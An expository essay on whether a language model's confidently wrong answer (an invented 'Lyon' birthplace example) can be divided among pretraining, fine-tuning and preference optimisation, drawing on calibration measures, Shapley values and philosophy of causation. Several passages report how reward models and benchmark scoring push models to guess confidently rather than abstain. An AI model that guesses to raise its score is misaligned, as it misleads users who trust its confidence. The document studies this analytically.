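# Why One Confident Error Cannot Be Divided Among Pretraining, Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Optimisation

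## Confident errors and the three stages of training

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Developers train the model in three stages, first on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on example prompts paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then on judgements about which of several answers is better (preference optimisation). Each later stage starts from the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that the previous stage produced. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

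Models built this way sometimes make confident errors, which are wrong answers given a probability close to 1. These do more damage than ordinary mistakes because many systems pass on any answer above a confidence threshold and send only the rest to a person, who catches a wrong answer at 0.4 but never sees one at 0.97. People who find a confident error often want to know how much of it to blame on each stage of training.

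### What each stage takes in and hands on

In pretraining, the model reads raw text and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next at every position. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 for a token the model rated at 0.5 and 4.61 for one it rated at 0.01. Nobody labels any sentence as true or false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as density estimation, or fitting a probability distribution to text. The resulting base model continues a text in the manner of its training texts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the scale involved. It describes a family of models whose data and checkpoints are all public, with a main pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

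SFT trains the model on prompts paired with answers to imitate. The objective is still next-token prediction, now on the example answers, but the model's behaviour changes. A base model may follow a question with another question, whereas the SFT checkpoint answers it. The model imitates the manner of the examples as well as their content, so if every example answers its question plainly, the model also learns to answer plainly. SFT datasets are small compared with pretraining data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for the SFT stage of OpenAI's InstructGPT. One of the Olmo 3 models used 2,152,112.

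Preference optimisation uses comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, and used the rankings to train a reward model that scores answers. They built the reward model from the SFT model by removing its last layer so that it would output a single number. During reinforcement learning, the SFT model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the SFT model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the SFT checkpoint, which served as the reference model. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the rankings themselves were noisy.

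In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a shorter method that trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or sampling answers during training. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. With either method, the training signal is a judgement of which answer is better, so whether an answer is true affects the signal only as far as the judge could tell.

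Actual pipelines have more than three stages. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual components of post-training, which is everything after the base model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe from Amazon, has eight steps, starting with SFT and ending with reinforcement learning from human feedback, with separate steps for reasoning, coding, search and other skills in between. The stages also overlap. The Olmo 3 developers put instruction data into a late phase of base-model training, and Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining updates into their reinforcement learning. Three stages are a simplification, but a safe one for the question of blame, because any difficulty in dividing an error among three stages will remain with eight.

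### The Lyon case, and what 0.98 measures

In an invented example, a user asks a deployed model for the birthplace of an obscure person who was born in Nantes. The model answers "Lyon", to which it assigns probability 0.98. For simplicity, each answer is a single token, and the remaining 0.02 is divided into 0.01 for "Paris", 0.006 for "I don't know" and 0.004 for "Nantes".

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, count a wrong answer as a confident error when its probability is at least 0.95, so Lyon qualifies. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer grows, so Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Even that penalises long sentences. Suppose the model had written an eight-token sentence, with "Lyon" still at 0.98, four filler words at 0.80 and three at 0.99. The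 geometric mean is 0.89, so the error no longer counts as confident, although the probability of "Lyon" hasn't changed. This happened with one SFT checkpoint that Huang and colleagues tested, which tends to answer in full sentences. On 22,267 questions, it made only 13 confident errors at the 0.95 threshold, compared with 1,473 at a threshold of 0.80.

The remedy is to look at the first token of the city's name, where the model chooses between cities. When an answer opens with filler ("The person was born in"), this is not the first token of the answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that when a word takes several tokens, the later ones get higher certainty on average than the first, probably because they only complete a word that the first has already selected. Two common measures are entropy and the margin. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0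 when one token has all the probability, and in the Lyon case it is 0.12, against 1.39 if the four answers were equally likely. The margin is the gap between the raw scores of the top two tokens, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For Lyon over Paris, that is the logarithm of 98, or about 4.6.

All of these numbers depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models and measured their probability after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. So "the model gives Lyon 0.98" means that it does so after one particular prompt, and anyone who compares two checkpoints has to hold the prompt fixed or account for the change.

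Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Most users see this stated confidence, which is separate from the token probability and is a weak guide to whether an answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age, and for five of them stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. That is one unusual task, but Kim and Kang also found that stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones in ordinary question answering.

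The remaining family of measures is agreement, which means asking the same question several times and seeing how often the answer repeats. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods into the same three families of token probabilities, self-reports and consistency across samples. For a one-token answer, agreement gives only a rough estimate of the token's probability, here 0.98. Ten samples drawn at the model's own probabilities will all be "Lyon" 82% of the time, because 0.98 to the tenth power is 0.82. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question on which a tuned model had made a confident error, and 68.4% of the errors came back as the same wrong name, so a checker who trusts repetition would have passed them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that the original work on semantic entropy, a well-known agreement measure, had already excluded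 confidently wrong answers as a different phenomenon from the one the measure was meant to catch.

In what follows, confidence means the token probability after a stated prompt, unless another measure is named. A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 or above.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers. So the Lyon error does not show that the model is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.98 should get about 20 of them wrong, and the Lyon error could be one of them.

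Detecting miscalibration requires many answers. The usual method sorts them into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 0.98 confidence, of which 70% are right, and 400 answers at 0.50, of which half are right. The gaps are 0.28 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168. The model makes 180 errors at 0.98 confidence, whereas a calibrated model would make about 12. Such figures are scarce for current systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and found no calibration results in any of them.

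Pretraining gives us a reason to expect base models to be roughly calibrated. If a base model assigned too much probability, overall, to everything it rated above some threshold, scaling all those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the pretraining loss. Kalai and colleagues use this to argue that a well-trained base model should have little such excess left. They also reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is less so. The argument covers only an average at a single threshold, so we can't use it to tell whether a model is overconfident about a particular birthplace.

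Calibration does not prevent errors either. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model must get some facts wrong when those facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthplace of an obscure person is also such a fact, so a calibrated base model should spread its probability over several cities.

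### Two sources of the same number

A model can assign an answer a probability of 0.98 for different reasons. The training text may state a fact so often and so consistently that the model has good grounds for a high probability. Or the high probability may come from a reward model applied to cases it was never trained on. Suppose labellers compared answers about well-known people, where they could check the facts, and preferred a plain correct answer to a hedged one. The reward model learns to score plain answers highly. When a question is about someone obscure, it gives a plain "Lyon" a high score too, though no comparison covered anyone like this person. Preference optimisation then raises the probability of answering that way, with no fact to support it.

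*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general problem. Labellers judge answers from one version of the model, but training then moves the model towards answers unlike those, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The book lists "confident but false answers" among the possible results. One reason Rafailov and colleagues give for penalising drift from the reference model is that the penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate. But limiting how far the answers drift is of little help with kinds of questions that nobody labelled.

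Confident errors can appear before any reward training. Huang and colleagues found more of them already after SFT in one line of models. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found highly certain wrong answers in base models as well as tuned ones, including cases where the model could produce the right answer. These findings complicate the account that *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites from Xie and colleagues (2026), which is roughly that likelihood training, including SFT, produces well-calibrated confidence and reward training produces false confidence.

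Simhi and colleagues reached that last finding by first asking each model a question directly, several times. If the model was consistently right, they counted the fact as known and looked for equivalent prompts that still produced a wrong answer. As a check, they altered the model's internal activations to steer it towards the truth. This corrected up to 22% of the errors where the fact was known and less than 8% where it was not, which modestly supports the distinction. In the Lyon case, the test would be whether some other wording reliably produces "Nantes". If one does, the model stored the fact but failed to use it, and if none does, the 0.98 was not based on knowledge of this birthplace.

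### Three features of one error

The error in the Lyon case has three parts. The model named Lyon rather than another wrong city, it answered when it could have said "I don't know", and it gave that answer with a confidence of 0.98.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The differences between these dates suggest that no single date had a high probability. So a model can answer when it should abstain, even when it isn't confident in any one answer.

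Kalai and colleagues trace the habit of answering largely to scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 points on average, while abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, the same guess would be worth −6 on average. Developers who tune their models to do well on the usual benchmarks are in effect selecting for guessing, though the scoring doesn't determine which city the model guesses.

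Suppose an earlier checkpoint of the Lyon model, given the same prompt, had assigned a probability of 0.60 to "I don't know", 0.30 to "Lyon", 0.06 to "Paris" and 0.04 to "Nantes". Lyon was already the leading city. If later training had only removed the option of abstaining and kept the ratios between the cities the same, Lyon would have risen from 0.30 to 0.75. The rest of the rise to 0.98 requires a sharpening among the cities that increases Lyon's lead over Paris from 5 to 1 to 98 to 1. Here the preference for Lyon came before the willingness to answer and the sharpening, which could have come from different stages or the same one. Other histories would also end at 0.98, such as one in which Lyon trailed Paris until SFT.

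Someone who asks how much of the error each stage caused wants to divide the 0.98 into three amounts, one each for pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation. Is such a division possible?

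## What dividing the credit would require

Credit for some joint work can be divided. If two people build a wall, one laying 600 bricks and the other 400, they did 60% and 40% of the bricklaying. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, their contributions have no common measure, and comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. The example comes from Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a genetics paper first published in 1974. Lewontin rejected the idea that so many inches of a man's height come from his genes and so many from his environment. Causes interact when the effect of one depends on what the others were, and Lewontin argued that it is then impossible, even in principle, to quantify how much each cause contributed to an individual event.

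Each later training stage works on weights that an earlier one produced, so the stages don't seem to make separate contributions that could simply be counted. Whether this rules out dividing the 0.98 among them depends on what "a share" means.

### Contribution and difference

Sober's 1988 paper *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 1994) distinguishes how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made. When gravity and an electric field both pull on a particle, the two are equal. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 units and the field alone by 2. Together they produce 5, so removing gravity reduces the acceleration by 3 units, the same amount gravity would produce alone.

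Interacting causes lack this property, so Sober holds that it is meaningless to ask how much each one contributed. The question of how much difference a cause made still has an answer, provided one states what would have been there in its place. Nobody can say how many inches of a plant's height came from its fertiliser, but a gardener can grow the same kind of plant with another fertiliser and measure the difference in height.

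Biologists had hoped to avoid the difficulty with the analysis of variance, which measures how much of the variation in a population is associated with each factor. Researchers could apply it to language models by training a few hundred on different corpora, SFT examples and preference data, and measuring how much of the variation in their confidence in "Lyon" is associated with each stage. Lewontin objected that the result describes only the population studied. If all the models share one corpus, pretraining accounts for none of the variation, even if a different corpus would have prevented the error in all of them.

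Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe fowl that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. Two farmers can measure this trait correctly and still disagree about its cause. One feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees only one strain turn yellow, and concludes that the trait is genetic. The other keeps only that strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from the diet.

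### Northcott and Demirtas on causal strength

Sober rejected talk of contributions because the causes have no common unit. Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, denies that they need one. Suppose a man calls his small dog just as a gust of wind blows it towards him. The call and the gust have no common unit, but one can still compare how much less the dog would have moved without each. In Northcott's view, the comparison requires only that at least one of the causes could produce some amount of the effect on its own. If a chemical reaction starts only when two lightning bolts strike at once, Northcott sees no ground for giving the bolt with more energy more credit, even though the bolts do have a common unit.

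*Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus its level with a stated alternative, while everything else stays the same. This definition applies to a single plant as well as to a population, so Northcott rejects the common view that an individual's traits cannot be apportioned among causes. But the strength assigned to a cause depends on which alternative it is compared with.

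Northcott imagines a field in which a third of the plants get expensive fertiliser and a third belong to the best breed. Raising the share on expensive fertiliser to 40% adds 3 units to the average height, while switching every plant to the best breed adds 5, so breed looks like the stronger cause. But raising the fertiliser share to half adds 7.5 and raising the breed share to two thirds adds 2.5, so fertiliser looks stronger. Breed and fertiliser do not interact here, so even the strengths of independent causes can be compared only once the alternative for each is stated. Northcott's strengths are answers to Sober's question about difference, and by his definition the strengths of several causes need not add up to the whole effect.

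*Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends the broader claim that one thing can be more of a cause than another. Some philosophers object that this makes no sense when every cause is necessary and none is sufficient. Demirtas answers with the example of a tank that has to hold ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven gallons and Timmy three, and nobody else has any water. It seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

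The philosopher Carolina Sartorio objects that measures of degrees of causation conflict. If many people shoot a victim at once and any one bullet would have killed, each bullet is sufficient for the death but not necessary. If a weaker bullet kills only with the help of a falling boulder, it is necessary but not sufficient. Measures can disagree about which shooter was more of a cause, depending on whether they give more weight to sufficiency or necessity. Demirtas replies that moral theories also disagree about which acts are right, and few people conclude that rightness is an illusion. This is a fair defence of degrees in general, but Demirtas defends no particular measure, so it is little help to someone who wants a number for pretraining.

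### The Lyon error in eight versions

Applying Northcott's definition to the Lyon error requires choosing an alternative for each stage. It is more useful to change only what seems relevant to the error than to remove a whole stage. Without pretraining, for example, the model would hardly produce sentences at all, so pretraining would get full credit for every answer, right or wrong. For pretraining, the alternative is the same corpus without the misleading text, which might be a few pages that confuse this person with a namesake from Lyon. For SFT, it is a dataset that includes examples of declining to answer, and for preference optimisation, it is a set of comparisons that do not favour an assured tone.

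Each stage can be actual or alternative, which makes eight possible models, all trained in the usual order. For each model, the table gives an invented probability p of "Lyon" after the same prompt, and the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. With all three alternatives, the log-odds of "Lyon" is −4. The actual pretraining (P) adds 3, the actual SFT (S) adds 2 and the actual preferences (R) add 3.

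| Actual stages | Log-odds of "Lyon" | Probability of "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 |
| P | −1 | 0.269 |
| S | −2 | 0.119 |
| R | −1 | 0.269 |
| P and S | 1 | 0.731 |
| P and R | 2 | 0.881 |
| S and R | 1 | 0.731 |
| P, S and R | 4 | 0.982 |

Each stage adds a fixed amount on the log-odds scale, whatever the other stages were, but the stages interact on the probability scale. Actual SFT raises the probability by 0.101 if the other two stages are alternatives (from 0.018 to 0.119), but by 0.462 if the pretraining was actual (from 0.269 to 0.731). A step of 2 in log-odds changes the probability a lot near 0.5 but very little near 0 or 1.

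The example is simpler than real training, where the stages' effects may not add up on either scale. For instance, a reward model built from the SFT checkpoint also changes when the pretraining corpus changes, so the same preferences may produce different rewards.

### Four ways to split the total

The three actual stages together raise the probability from 0.018 to 0.982. Here are four ways to divide that increase of 0.964.

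| Rule | Pretraining | SFT | Preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effects | 0.251 | 0.101 | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| Added in training order | 0.251 | 0.462 | 0.251 | 0.964 |
| Shapley values | 0.371 | 0.222 | 0.371 | 0.964 |
| Log-odds | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The removal effect of a stage is the change in the final model when someone replaces that stage with its alternative and reruns the later stages. Without the misleading text, the final probability would be 0.731, so the removal effect of pretraining is 0.982 − 0.731 = 0.251. The three effects sum to only 63% of the total because any two stages bring the probability to at least 0.731, so the third can add little.

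The removal effects can also sum to more than the total increase in probability. If "Lyon" had started at −6 and the stages had added the same amounts, the final probability would be 0.881, an increase of 0.878. The removal effects would be 0.612, 0.381 and 0.612, which sum to 1.605.

Maxwell and Sober (2025), in *Comparing the Strengths of Two Causes of an Effect*, call this kind of comparison "zeroing-out". They contrast it with "adding-in", which starts with none of the causes and adds just one. In the table, both methods give the same numbers, but only because the log-odds run symmetrically from −4 to 4. If they started at −6, adding the actual pretraining alone would raise the probability by 0.045, while removing it alone would lower the probability by 0.612. Maxwell and Sober show that the two methods can also differ on which of two causes was stronger.

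**Adding in training order.** Swapping in the actual stages one at a time, in training order, raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.269, then 0.731, then 0.982. The increases always sum to the total change. SFT now gets the largest share, 0.462, although it had the smallest removal effect and adds the least in log-odds. Its share is so large because it is added when the probability is near the middle of the scale. If SFT had been added first, its share would have been 0.101.

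Advertisers use a cruder rule based on order. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes "last-click attribution", which gives all the credit for a purchase to the last advertisement the customer clicked on, even if earlier ones had made the customer more responsive. Under the same rule, preference optimisation would get all the blame for the Lyon error, because the probability passed 0.95 only at that stage.

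**Shapley values.** The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Here it averages a stage's effect over all six orders in which one could swap in the actual stages. Pretraining adds 0.251 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.612 in the two where it comes second and 0.251 in the two where it comes last, which averages 0.371. These are only orders of moving through the table, so they don't require a model that goes through SFT before pretraining.

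On the log-odds scale, the split into 3, 2 and 3 does not depend on the order in which the stages are considered. Their effects add, as the forces of gravity and electricity do, so each stage's contribution equals the difference it makes. However, this holds only because the example assumes it. A given change in log-odds also does not correspond to a fixed change in probability. An increase of three units raises the probability by 0.251 if it starts from −4 and by 0.612 if it starts from −2, so explaining where the 0.98 came from still requires choosing an order or an average.

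### What the Shapley axioms assume

Shapley values are better justified than the other rules because they follow from four axioms, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) sets out. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the whole. Symmetry gives equal shares to two stages that are interchangeable in every combination. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a stage that never makes a difference. Linearity implies that the shares of an average over many questions are the averages of the shares for each question. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four, so anyone who accepts the axioms gets a single answer without having to choose an order for the stages.

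Lewontin would have rejected the efficiency axiom, which requires dividing the whole effect among the causes, including the part that exists only because they worked together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers the case where an outcome occurs only if every member of a group takes part, and there efficiency and symmetry force equal shares. The bricklayer and the mason who mixed the mortar would each get half the credit for the wall, even if one worked for an hour and the other for a week. This equal split is a convention, and measuring their work more closely would not change it.

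Symmetry ignores a stage's place in the sequence, which some people may want to take into account. An SFT team, for example, receives a finished base model and might reasonably answer for what it did to that model. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that dropping symmetry, while keeping the other axioms and adding a condition called monotonicity, leaves a family of rules, each a weighted average over the possible orders. Putting all the weight on the training order gives 0.251, 0.462 and 0.251 again.

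The axioms also do not determine which scale or alternatives to use. The Shapley shares differ little between scales, at 38.5%, 23% and 38.5% for probability and 37.5%, 25% and 37.5% for log-odds, but changing an alternative can matter much more. Suppose the alternative SFT dataset had contained only a few examples of declining, so that it added 1 to the log-odds instead of 0. Replacing the actual SFT dataset with this one would leave the probability of "Lyon" at 0.953. The removal effect of SFT would shrink from 0.101 to 0.029, and the model would still make a confident error.

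### Shares of 300% and shares of zero

The error counts as confident only if "Lyon" reaches 0.95. Of the eight models, only the one with all three actual stages reaches that threshold. The next highest, with actual pretraining and preferences, reaches 0.881. Replacing any one stage would therefore have prevented the confident error, so assigning each stage the share that its replacement would have prevented gives each 100%, for a total of 300%.

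Epidemiologists are used to causal shares that sum to more than 100%. In a hypothetical example from Rothman and Greenland, the rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years is 12 among people who smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink and 4 among those who only smoke. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 of every 12 (67%). The shares sum to 142% because some cases needed both causes and are counted once for each.

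Rothman and Greenland use this to expose a mistake in an old argument about cancer at work. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that occupational exposures caused as much as 40% of cancers. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that there wasn't 40% left. But the sum of such percentages has no upper limit, so the total for other causes doesn't restrict the share due to work. It would be the same mistake to rule out pretraining as a cause of the Lyon error on the grounds that SFT already accounts for all of it.

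At 0.95 the example resembles both Northcott's lightning and Demirtas's tank, which lead to different verdicts. Raising "Lyon" from log-odds of −4 to a probability of 0.95 takes about 6.9 units of log-odds. The three stages supply 8 and no two of them supply more than 6, so all three are needed. By Northcott's reasoning about the lightning bolts, SFT with its 2 units deserves as much credit for the crossing as pretraining with its 3. By Demirtas's reasoning about the tank, pretraining contributed more. Northcott and Demirtas both defend causal strength, so agreeing on that much would not settle how to divide the credit.

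The shares also depend on the threshold. At 0.85, the actual pretraining and preferences are enough without the actual SFT, and no combination missing either of them reaches the threshold. The actual SFT therefore never changes whether the model reaches it, and its Shapley share falls from a third to zero.

Suppose someone instead asks why the model gives "Lyon" a probability of at least 0.10. Any one of the actual stages is enough, since even SFT alone gives 0.119. Replacing any single stage leaves the probability at 0.731 or higher, so each stage's removal effect on this outcome is zero, even though replacing all three would lower the probability to 0.018.

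A stage can take part in producing an error even if its removal effect is zero. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. In its example, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even though the shell would have killed him anyway. Similarly, if the base model already gave "Lyon" a probability of 0.269, pretraining took that probability past 0.10, even though later stages would have done so anyway.

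Greenland and Robins also show that case counts cannot always show which cases an exposure helped to cause. In one of their examples, 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of a nuclear test, and 18 would have done so without the radiation, so the excess is 6 cases. If the radiation gave 6 people leukaemia and did not affect the others, it played a part in only those 6 cases. If it brought everyone's leukaemia forward by five years, it played a part in all 24. A perfect comparison group would have 18 cases either way. Retraining a model without one stage has the same limitation, because it shows what would have happened without that stage but not how the actual model got its answer.

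### An undefined split and missing cells

All of these disagreements arose even though every entry in the table was known, so no further experiment could resolve them. The split is undefined until someone chooses a rule. Luo and colleagues show how much this choice can matter, using real lung cancer rates for workers exposed to smoking, asbestos, both or neither. For a worker exposed to both, a rule that treats the two causes evenly assigns 52% of the responsibility to smoking and 46% to asbestos. With the same rates, a rule that treats exposure at work as more blameworthy assigns 40–41% to smoking and 56–57% to asbestos. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to judgement about the particular case.

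Philosophers still disagree about whether to speak of degrees of causation at all. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues against it, using the paper itself as an example. Suppose one author had the idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Each contributed the most by some measure, and Baron, Beebee and colleagues see no reason to call any one of these measures the degree of causation.

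Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can be useful without being unique, for example when scientists have to decide which of many causes to work on first. They also cite experiments in which people give consistent graded judgements. But these judgements depend on more than what each cause did. If winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as the stronger cause, apparently because it is rarer. Neither side claims that there is one correct measure, which is the point that matters for the Lyon error.

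In practice, nobody has the full table. The saved checkpoints fill at most three of its eight cells: the base model for P, the SFT checkpoint for P and S, and the final model for all three. Even three is too many, because the model in cell P has been through the alternative SFT and preferences, whereas the base model has been through neither. The other five cells describe models that nobody trained. Their values are non-identifiable, meaning that different values fit all the observations. The table below shows the original example beside two others that agree with it on all three checkpoints.

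| | Original example | "Lyon" requires the misleading text | The misleading text makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| P and S | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| P, S and R | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| None | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.269 |
| S | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.731 |
| R | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.881 |
| P and R | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| S and R | 0.731 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| **Removal effect of pretraining** | 0.251 | 0.964 | 0 |
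| **Shapley value of pretraining** | 0.371 | 0.668 | 0 |

Someone who has only the checkpoints cannot tell these cases apart, even after choosing a rule. Removing the misleading text from the corpus would have prevented the error in the middle column but changed nothing in the last.

Developers can fill some of the missing cells by training the models, and error rates sometimes put bounds on the rest. A narrower question needs fewer cells. The removal effect of SFT, for example, depends only on the final model and the model with alternative SFT, so one retraining run would give an estimate without any rule for dividing the credit. For pretraining, the answer depends on whether SFT and preference optimisation could have led the model to "Lyon" without the misleading text, or only brought out something that pretraining had stored.

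## Fine-tuning depends on what pretraining stored

Kalai and colleagues' result on facts without a pattern holds even if every sentence in the corpus is true, so a base model can get a birthplace wrong without training on any misleading text. How SFT then affects gaps in the model's knowledge depends on which facts the model has stored and how firmly.

### Errors from error-free text

The proof compares generating true statements with recognising them. It uses a test in which half the statements come from the training text, so they are true, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can be used as a classifier on this test. If there are F plausible false statements, the classifier labels a statement true when the model gives it a probability above 1/F, and false otherwise.

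A model that does badly on this test must also generate errors. If it gives a false statement a probability above 1/F, it will sometimes produce that statement. If it gives many true statements a probability below 1/F, the argument needs calibration. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about as much probability in total as they have in the training text. The true ones can take up only a little of this, because each gets at most 1/F, so the rest goes to false statements. Adding the two cases gives

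error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − T/F − δ,

where T is the number of true statements and δ is the model's miscalibration at the threshold.

Suppose a corpus covers the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, so T is 1,000 and F is 364,000. The base model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days for the other 200 people. Each statement about those 200 people gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold, so the judge rejects all 200 true statements about them. These make up 20% of the true half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Here δ is 0, so the error rate must be at least 0.2 − 0.003 = 0.197. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

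Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will lack using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If a corpus contains ten birthday statements, four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three obscure people, then about 30% of further birthday statements should concern people the corpus has not covered. The model may well memorise the three birthdays it saw once, but they indicate how many similar facts the corpus missed.

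The resulting bound is weaker than the rule of thumb that if 20% of facts are seen once, the error rate is at least 20%. For N training statements, it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the share seen once, along with δ and a small term for the number of possible wrong answers. With a share of 20% and δ at 0, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million birthday statements and at least 18% for 100 million. Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the general pattern, with errors rising roughly linearly as the share of facts seen once grows.

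Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model can learn recurring regularities such as grammar without the errors it can make on one-off details. *Innovation* (2026) reaches a related result that does not weaken as the corpus grows. Under its assumptions, a model that produces anything true beyond its training data must also produce falsehoods at a comparable rate.

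Even so, errors aren't inevitable in the finished model. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated as a model of text. In the simulations, giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made calibration worse and in some cases halved the errors. Later training stages can also reduce errors while worsening calibration, because they no longer aim only to match the distribution of text.

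### What a fine-tuning example teaches

Suppose an SFT example pairs a question about a certain painter's birthplace with the correct answer, "Lille". Training on it raises the probability of "Lille" after that question. If pretraining linked the painter's name to Lille, training can do this by making the model rely more on names when it answers. If there is no such link, training can instead make the model name a typical French city in response to any question about a French birthplace.

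*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studied this with a small artificial dataset in which each fact had three tokens: a subject, a relation and an answer. Some subjects appeared very often in pretraining, but most appeared rarely. Fine-tuning then replaced the relation token with a new one, so the model had to learn that the new token meant the same thing. Every fact used in fine-tuning and testing was correct and had appeared in pretraining.

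Ghosal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest, even though the pretrained model could reproduce all of them in their original form. The gap shrank when they pretrained for longer and grew when they made the corpus more uneven. So how much the choice of SFT dataset mattered depended on pretraining.

To explain this, they analysed a one-layer transformer, in which attention determines how much each token in the prompt contributes to the answer. A fact's salience is the score that the subject token alone gives to the correct answer, and it increases with how often the fact appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning on a high-salience fact shifts attention towards the subject. When a fact has low salience, the token that marks the type of question can predict the answer better, and training then shifts attention to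 that token instead. Because that token appears in every question of the type, the shift affects all subjects, including those absent from the fine-tuning data.

The model gets a fact wrong once attention to the fact's subject falls below a constant divided by the fact's salience. If the constant is 1, the threshold is 0.2 for a fact with salience 5 and 0.4 for one with salience 2.5. Fine-tuning that lowers attention from 0.5 to 0.3 therefore makes the model get the second fact wrong but not the first, although both are still in the weights.

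Ghosal and colleagues also tested real pretrained models. They collected questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and split them in half by how well known the subject was. They trained models on each half, then tested them on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the well-known half and 37.4% after the obscure half. In Llama-7B, training on the obscure half also led to less attention on the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

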